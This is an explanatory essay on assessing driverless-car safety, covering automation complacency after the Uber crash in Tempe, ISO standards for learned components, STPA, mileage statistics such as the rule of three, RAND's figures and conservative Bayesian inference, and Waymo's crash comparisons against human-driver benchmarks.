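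Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) cites research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the view that people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. He adds that several carmakers planned to skip Level 3 for this reason. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. Its few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

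Complacency undermines the obvious way to calculate a supervisor's benefit, which is to multiply the machine's error rate by the chance that the supervisor misses an error. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 99 out of 100, so that it crashes every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable, by this calculation it will crash only every million miles. But an operator who sees an error just once in 10,000 miles may pay less attention. If she now catches 90 out of 100, the car still crashes every 100,000 miles. If she catches only half, it crashes every 20,000 miles, five times as often as before the improvement.

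These figures are invented, but they show why a catch rate from early trials, when the machine makes mistakes every day, may not apply to a better version. The operator and the machine may also fail at the same time, since darkness makes it hard for both cameras and people to see the road. The operator also needs enough time to react, and in Tempe had only 0.2 seconds after the alarm. Soldiers who supervise largely automatic weapons can face similar difficulties, as they did when Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

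Developers can respond by monitoring the supervisor. Uber afterwards put a second person in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time, which the NTSB thought began to address the problem. But monitoring can also fail. ISO describes a Level 2 car that steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the cabin camera fails to detect the inattention. All three must happen at once, but driving at night could make each of them more likely.

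### Learned components

Driverless cars rely heavily on machine learning to recognise their surroundings, and ISO considers the weaknesses covered by its standard particularly relevant to such software. Developers of ordinary software can write down what it should do, and a reviewer can check that document for gaps. Developers who teach a program to recognise pedestrians give it many labelled images. Nobody writes a full definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so the images have to imply one. If hardly any of the images show a person pushing a bicycle, the requirements have a gap that no reviewer will find in a document.

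A learned component can also make serious errors on inputs unlike its training data, sometimes with high confidence scores. For example, a stitching robot trained on videos of healthy tissue might misjudge the edge of a wound in a patient with heavy scarring. Its average accuracy in tests could still be excellent if few test videos showed scars.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component, use those to derive requirements for the data, build an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitor it in use. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies to autonomous machines in general and divides similar work into six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements,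 managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the machine.

In a hypothetical case, developers require a car to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres, including at night and when a parked car partly hides them. Under AMLAS, they would have to show that their data are relevant to the roads where the car will drive, complete enough to include people with bicycles and wheelchairs, balanced between such groups, and accurately labelled. They would verify the model on separate data, so that it could not pass by fitting the test examples. Having to state what the data should contain makes omissions easier to spot, but whoever writes the requirements can still forget something.

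### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding unsafe commands rather than broken parts. ISO 21448 lists it as one way to find triggering conditions, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tested it for this purpose on an autonomous vehicle.

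Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. Next, they ask in what circumstances each command would be unsafe. The results for the braking command in the Tempe car might be as follows.

| Braking command | Circumstances that make it unsafe |
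|---|---|
| Not given | A person is about to enter the car's path |
| Given | The road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind |
| Given too late | The software waits while a person is already in the car's path |
| Stopped too soon | The person is still in the car's path |

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe command could come about. For the late command, they would find that the software waited partly to let the operator brake, but gave her no signal that it was waiting, so she might reasonably expect the car to brake. Each controller could leave the braking to the other even though nothing was broken. This is easy to see after the crash, but an analyst in 2017 would have had to think of it unprompted. STPA also produces no probabilities, so analysts who use it to identify a danger cannot use it to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

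### Can the list of scenarios be complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can show the list of scenarios is complete. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, saw no mature method for finding triggering conditions systematically.

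*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the term "hazardous event" is ambiguous in the standard and that related ambiguities affect the definition of safety of the intended functionality. Assessors who interpret the term differently may count different events and so get different rates. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025, though not necessarily because of these ambiguities.

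One reply is that developers do not need a complete list, as long as they can show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown scenario in which it would behave dangerously. Statisticians can estimate such a probability without knowing what is missing. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If engineers record a million kilometres and meet 50 triggering conditions exactly once each, the chance of meeting a new one in the next kilometre is about one in 20,000.

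This works only if the recorded kilometres are representative of future driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues think that observing traffic from fixed points is unlikely to be enough, and that developers need data from customers' cars. Even these cars may fail to record a triggering condition because their sensors did not detect it, which would make the estimate too low.

Developers can also make safety depend less on the list. A smaller operational design domain contains fewer surprises, and when Uber resumed testing it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Developers can also design the car to track every moving object and brake for anything heading into its path. Such a car would not have needed to know whether Herzberg was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. It would probably also brake more often for plastic bags and other harmless things, and Uber introduced the one-second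 delay because of false alarms of this kind.

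## How much harm-free operation proves

Driving on public roads partly makes up for the incomplete list of scenarios. A car there meets scenarios its developers didn't foresee about as often as it will in later use, and its parts fail about as often too. A long record without harm is therefore evidence about both kinds of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the cars have driven and how rare the harm is.

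### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of λ per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the others. The expected number of deaths in n miles is λn, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

(λn)ᵏ × e^(−λn) / k!

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Under the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare events, a driverless fleet with the same death rate would have a 34% chance of completing 100 million miles without a death, a 37% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two. A clean record over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

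When k is 0, the formula reduces to e^(−λn). The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians usually look for the one at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n units of exposure with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

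For example, if a surgical robot completes 3,000 operations without tearing a vessel, the true rate of tears could still be as high as one in 1,000. A hospital would need 60,000 operations without a tear to show a rate as low as the invented robot arm's, which was one in 20,000. An autonomous weapon that has attacked 150 targets without an unintended engagement might still make one in every 50 attacks. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if one event occurs, and to about 6.3 if two occur.

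The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It is easily misread as the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the assessor knew about the machine beforehand.

### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. They treated each mile as a separate trial with a probability F of a death. For a confidence level C, the distance is

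n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are probably no worse than the benchmark. Estimating their death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The 95% margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96√x, which is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. That fraction falls to 20% when x is about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

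Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers can take even more miles. Suppose the cars are 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars 43. That difference of 11 is about as large as random variation could plausibly produce, so a study of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance requires 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, the same 80% chance would require 215 billion.

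Larger improvements are much easier to detect. If the cars prevented 80% of deaths, the Poisson formula implies that 580 million miles would be enough. Human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance. The cars would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, which is few enough to show that they are safer.

Kalra and Paddock of RAND concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough before their release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it would have passed 275 million in early July. Waymo drove most of these miles in commercial service, so they don't contradict RAND's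 conclusion about testing before release.

The distance also does not establish the risk of death. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and people can disagree about which deaths to count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). If an assessor counts one death against the fleet, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

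The required distance also depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. *Driving to Safety* used the rate for all motor vehicles on American roads, including motorcycles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) used a higher rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, which on its own would cut the distance from 275 million miles to 211 million. But it also required the cars to be twice as safe as human drivers and then doubled the distance as a safety margin, giving 844 million miles.

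### Injuries, serious injuries and deaths

The required distance is inversely proportional to the rate of the outcome. The table applies RAND's three calculations to outcomes of different severity. The two injury rates are Waymo's benchmarks for human driving in the cities where it operates, and they count the vehicles involved in crashes with those injuries. The death rate is RAND's national figure, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

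| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles for an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 25 million | 33 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 460 million | 590 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |

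A few hundred million miles of driving therefore provide a lot of evidence about injuries, a fair amount about serious injuries and little about deaths. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate depends on assuming that driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. If they do, a large fall in serious injuries would mean a similar fall in deaths.

The ratio of deaths to injuries may be different for driverless cars than for human drivers. A car might avoid nearly all the ordinary collisions at junctions but, very rarely, fail to detect a person on a fast road. It would have an excellent injury record even though its few crashes were unusually deadly. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category partly because a technology that caused only fatal injuries would otherwise look safe. Even so, a handful of deaths can be hard to notice among the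 more frequent injuries.

### Constant conditions and independent events

These calculations assume that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, Littlewood's co-author in 1993, pointed this out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He still thought RAND's conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is how far a car has driven without an accident.

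The risk may vary from mile to mile. Driving may be more dangerous at night, for example. A clean record then puts an upper limit on the average risk over the miles driven, and that average applies to future driving only if the mix of conditions stays the same. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles by day and 5 by night. If it does a tenth of its driving at night, its average is 0.95, slightly better than the human rate in 2013. If the same car later does half its driving at night, the average rises to 2.75.

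In practice the mix changes often. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The second assumption, that events are independent, is doubtful for a fleet because its cars, unlike human drivers, share software and maps. Suppose that deaths come ten at a time, when a faulty map misleads many cars on the same night. A clean record of n miles then puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such nights, but each one kills ten people, so the bound on deaths is 30/n. The fleet would have to drive ten times as far to support the same claim.

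Software decisions made in close succession are also related. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and say that treating its decisions as independent is an approximation at best. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If a log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their type, an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

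### Changing software

Developers update driving software frequently, and every release is, strictly speaking, a new system. Miles driven on the old version count towards the new one's record only to the extent that the new version is at least as safe. This is often likely, because developers release updates to improve the car. But retraining a learned component may also alter its behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to change.

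Counting only the miles driven by the current software version would leave very little evidence. Suppose a company drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo does, and replaces its software every quarter. Even with no deaths, it could show only that each version's rate was below about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate of 2013.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that separating them by release would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up a large share of the total, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' emergency braking systems in a similar way. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but the combined record is weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo says it assesses each new version separately before using it.

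Combining the records of different versions becomes misleading if a developer keeps the old miles but discards the old crashes. Suppose a fleet has a fatal crash after 100 million miles, the developer corrects the fault, and the fleet drives another 175 million miles without a death. The developer might claim 275 million miles without a relevant death. This would be fair only if the developer were certain that the correction worked and caused no other problem. Otherwise the developer must either count the death or count only the miles driven since the correction.

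Another approach is to model how reliability improves as the software is updated. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's tests, during which the company kept updating its software. They studied disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over. In a later paper, most of the same researchers considered forecasts from such models useful for planning but not for safety decisions. Takeovers are far more common than deaths, and a drop in takeovers does not necessarily bring a similar drop in fatal crashes.

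### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a car before it starts to drive, such as the results of design reviews and tests of its emergency systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the car's driving record. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible death rate seems, and updates it as the car drives. But hardly anyone can justify every detail of a prior, and when there are few or no deaths, the result may depend mostly on the details that the assessor made up.

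*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a form of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. Of all the priors consistent with this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

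In the example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, but the claim is only that it is no more dangerous than they are. The worst prior gives a 90% probability that the car just meets the goal and a 10% probability that it is barely more dangerous than a human driver. This prior is the worst because driving is least likely to reveal that a car is unsafe when it is only barely unsafe.

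The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 19/9. A car that meets its goal is almost certain to have a clean record over the distances involved, while the unsafe car has one with probability e^(−λn), where λ is the human death rate. The required distance is then given by

e^(−λn) = 9/19, so n ≈ 69 million miles.

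This is a quarter of RAND's figure. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the evidence must multiply them by 171 to reach 95% confidence. That requires 476 million miles of driving.

The same arithmetic works for more modest claims. A hospital might want to show that a robot tears a vessel in fewer than one operation in 1,000. If it is already 90% confident that the robot meets a goal of one in 10,000, it would need about 830 operations without a tear, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

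### The influence of the prior

One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the 69-million-mile example, driving raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles to reach that level. Anyone who doubts that the developers had a 90% chance of building a car 100 times as safe as a human driver has little reason to accept the result.

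Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from experience with similar systems, especially simple emergency systems that engineers can check by established methods. This is possible in principle, but a prior of 90% is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method with an unbroken record, an observer with no earlier opinion would need to know of eight comparable projects that had all met their targets to reach 90%. No one has yet shown that even one driverless car is 100 times as safe as human drivers.

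With this method, two assessors can see that one needs 69 million miles and the other 476 million because they started with different confidence in the design, and they can argue about the evidence for that confidence. The method also limits what a company can claim, since no amount of harm-free driving will support a death rate lower than the design goal. However, the worst-case prior for one question may be too optimistic for another.

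By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million to nearly 1.6 billion miles, even for an assessor who started out 90% confident that the car met its goal. That belief allows for the possibility that a car meeting its goal is almost perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone. In this worst case, a single death is strong evidence that the car has missed its goal, and it takes a great deal of driving without another death to outweigh it. Under the rule of three, one death raises the requirement only from 275 million to 435 million miles.

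### Evidence from an earlier version

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver. How far the new version must drive to support the same claim depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

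| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt about an update adds 19 million miles to the harm-free driving required. At 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessment of the old version began with 90% confidence that it met its design goal, whereas the assessor knows the new version only by comparison with the old. If there is separate evidence that the new version meets the goal, the assessor should use it.

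An extremely long clean record for the old version can even make the new one harder to approve. Such a record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect. In the worst case, the assessor's remaining doubt is concentrated on the possibility that only the old version was nearly perfect, and more miles driven by the old version would not help rule that out.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either counting all the earlier evidence or discarding it when operating conditions change. In its numerical example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car meets its goal in each season and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4%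 confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%.

The 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. These numbers depend on the chosen beliefs, so they do not give a general rule for converting old miles into new ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, although they may matter more than the seasons for a company that changes its software often.

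A company can limit the danger by introducing each version gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet expands in stages as safe operation accumulates, so that few people are exposed while the evidence is weakest. If a company that drives 50 million miles a quarter gave a new version to 2% of its cars, those cars would cover a million miles that quarter. At the human benchmark rate they would have about four injury crashes, so the company could probably tell if the new version injured people as often as human drivers do. But even at the human death rate, the expected number of deaths would be only about 0.01, so the company would learn almost nothing about the version's death rate before it had to decide whether to update the other 98%.

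## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

A driverless fleet's crash rate means little without a benchmark, usually the crash rate of human drivers in the same places. Comparing them requires crash counts and miles driven for both groups. The two crash counts come from records that serve different purposes, so a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### What a fair comparison needs

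Comparisons of crash rates have to count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, these included very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which seldom mention such scrapes. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

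The crash records for driverless cars and human drivers also have to be similarly complete. IIHS estimates that human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, partly because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Robotaxis have sensors that record even minor collisions, and a regulator can act against the company for leaving one out. Comparing raw counts of reported crashes therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

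The comparison also depends on which roads the cars use. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars drive, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A hypothetical fleet with a rate of 4 would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice as dangerous as those in Phoenix.

The last requirement, a common unit of counting, is the easiest to miss. In an example from Waymo, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A driverless car also travels 100 miles, then hits a car from outside its fleet, so its company records one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car seems to crash twice as often, although every car in the example went 100 miles before crashing. The gap disappears if the analyst counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes,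 because the human drivers then have two in 200 miles, the same rate as the driverless car.

The same mistake is easy to make with national statistics. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the first figure instead of the second makes it look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

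Counting injured people instead would create a different problem, because a driverless fleet's injury rate would fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before. In a larger fleet, cars hit each other more often, and the injuries from such a crash are spread over the miles of two fleet cars instead of one.

### The study of 56.7 million miles

Waymo's researchers tried to meet these requirements in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. They took human crashes from police reports and human mileage from state records, and restricted both to the types of vehicle, road and location in which Waymo operated. They also raised the human count of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

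Another adjustment accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3 per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 2 = 5. Waymo applies the same weighting to small areas of each city.

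The study found significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision.

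Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types, but for a rare type this may only mean that there were too few crashes to detect a difference.

The measured benefit depends on which crashes are counted. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, the same team found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The figures for injuries and airbags are more reliable because minor crashes are harder to match between the two sets of records.

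### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost five times as many miles as in that study. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together are enough to calculate the crash counts. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%, so the expected number was 55/0.9482, or about 58, and Waymo's cars had 3.

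| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution and treat the benchmark as exact. For three observed crashes, the plausible range for the true average is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Ignoring random variation in the benchmark has little effect on the intervals, because the benchmark is based on billions of miles of human driving. The intervals also leave out errors in how Waymo built the benchmark, which could matter more.

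Waymo also describes the serious-crash result as "20x fewer". That is the best single estimate, but the interval runs from about 7 to 94 times fewer.

Waymo's serious-crash figure has improved with each recent edition, from 92% fewer crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. If the human benchmark stayed near its present 0.21 per million miles, all three percentages correspond to about three Waymo crashes. So the count has apparently not risen in the last 100 million miles, during which human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes. This isn't strong evidence that the cars improved, because at its earlier rate Waymo would have expected only about two more, with a one-in-six chance of none.

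Some serious crashes may also be missing from the count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it as "unknown" if it could not obtain the report before publication. Recent crashes seem the most likely to be marked this way. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the total would rise from three to six and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, with a lower bound of about 77%.

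The injury figures are based on many more crashes, enough to compare the main types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
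| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions, which make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of those expected of human drivers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, told the Senate Commerce Committee in a February 2026 letter that about 80% of all Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with a national average of about 30% (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

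Waymo's cars had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would have had. These crashes made up a larger share of the total because other types fell even more. The larger share could still point to a weakness, for instance if the cars brake in ways that surprise the driver behind.

Waymo's figures include every crash regardless of fault, but individual reports can help show who caused each one. The essay *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* reviews 45 Waymo crashes and blames no driver for five of them. In three of those five, a passenger getting out of a Waymo opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter, and in another a wheel fell off a car. Waymo's software might have handled four other crashes better, according to the essay. These are one reader's judgements, and they don't show how often human drivers would have avoided the same crashes.

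### Fatal crashes

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. Witherite Law Group, a Texas injury law firm that campaigns on robotaxi safety, said in a press release that federal reports on Waymo vehicles since 2021 include two deaths. The figure does not indicate who was at fault. Waymo's mileage total ends in June 2026, before the Dallas death that August.

If both deaths occurred within the 271.3 million miles, the fleet had two deaths over that distance. Human drivers would have had about three at the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 95% interval around a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to more than double it. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes motorways and country roads. In addition, it counts deaths per mile driven, whereas the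 reports on Waymo include any death in a crash involving one of its cars. This is the same mismatch as in the two-car example, and it makes Waymo look worse.

The fall in serious crashes would imply a similar fall in deaths only if Waymo's cars had the same ratio of deaths to serious crashes as human drivers. For human drivers, the national death rate and Waymo's benchmark imply very roughly one death for every 19 vehicles in crashes with a serious injury or worse. If both deaths occurred in Waymo's three serious crashes, its ratio would be two deaths for every three. But Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked, so the three may not account for both deaths. Two deaths are also too few to establish a pattern.

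### The data and the benchmark

Some critics doubt the broader result as well. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the journalist David Zipper answers that we do not know.

Waymo runs the fleet and also writes the studies, which is one reason to doubt the results. However, the crash reports are public, and Waymo lists which ones it counted under each outcome, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo alone. But an ordinary error in mileage could not explain the result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage by a factor of 5.6 to hide an injury rate equal to that of human drivers.

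Shaun Kildare, research director of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called Waymo's mileage "kind of a drop in the bucket", since Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. This comparison is misleading for injuries. The uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had and how far its rate is from the benchmark, and hardly at all on its share of national traffic. Waymo gives the example of a class of 20 pupils in a district where 30% fail an exam. If only one of the 20 fails, the class is significantly better than the district, whether the district has 1,000 pupils or 100,000. Kildare's objection is much stronger for deaths.

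The adjustment for unreported injuries also favours Waymo. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it counts every 68 human crashes in the police records as 100. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for any particular city. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries or for crashes that set off airbags, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

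The choice of roads has a larger effect on the comparison. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, so its results apply only to surface streets, in cities with little snow. The benchmarks also cannot account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than people do, and too high if it does a smaller share.

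The benchmark also explains most of the difference between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, because the San Francisco benchmark is more than three times as high. Compared with the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco rate would be only 66% lower. An error in adjusting the benchmark for where the cars drive could therefore change a city's result considerably.

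The comparison leaves out other harms. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and Hawkins notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. Most cases in which a car passes a stopped school bus or drives onto a railway track don't appear there either.

### Empty cars

In the same letter, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved a car with no passengers. An empty car has nobody aboard to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. The group's president, Cathy Chase, argued that this lowers the injury rate for a reason that may have nothing to do with safe driving.

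Waymo concedes that empty cars account for part of the benefit but points out that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%. The 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is even harder to attribute to empty cars.

The empty cars could explain only part of the overall reduction, by a rough calculation. The assumption least favorable to Waymo is that none of the crashes with an empty car injured anybody. All 183 injury crashes would then come from the 55% of crashes in which someone was aboard. If every car had carried a passenger, Waymo would have had about 183/0.55, or 333, injury crashes, which is still two thirds fewer than the expected 1,024. The true effect of the empty cars is almost certainly smaller than this, since empty cars can hit occupied ones.

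Robotaxis also drive some miles without passengers. If a robotaxi drove half a mile empty for every mile with a passenger, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven would become about 1 per million miles with a passenger, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77. But if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi would add traffic, and its crashes would add to those of human drivers.

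### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers around them, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it does this to measure the effect of its service on existing traffic. The comparison does not show whether a passenger would be safer in a robotaxi than in a car driven by a sober, attentive friend.

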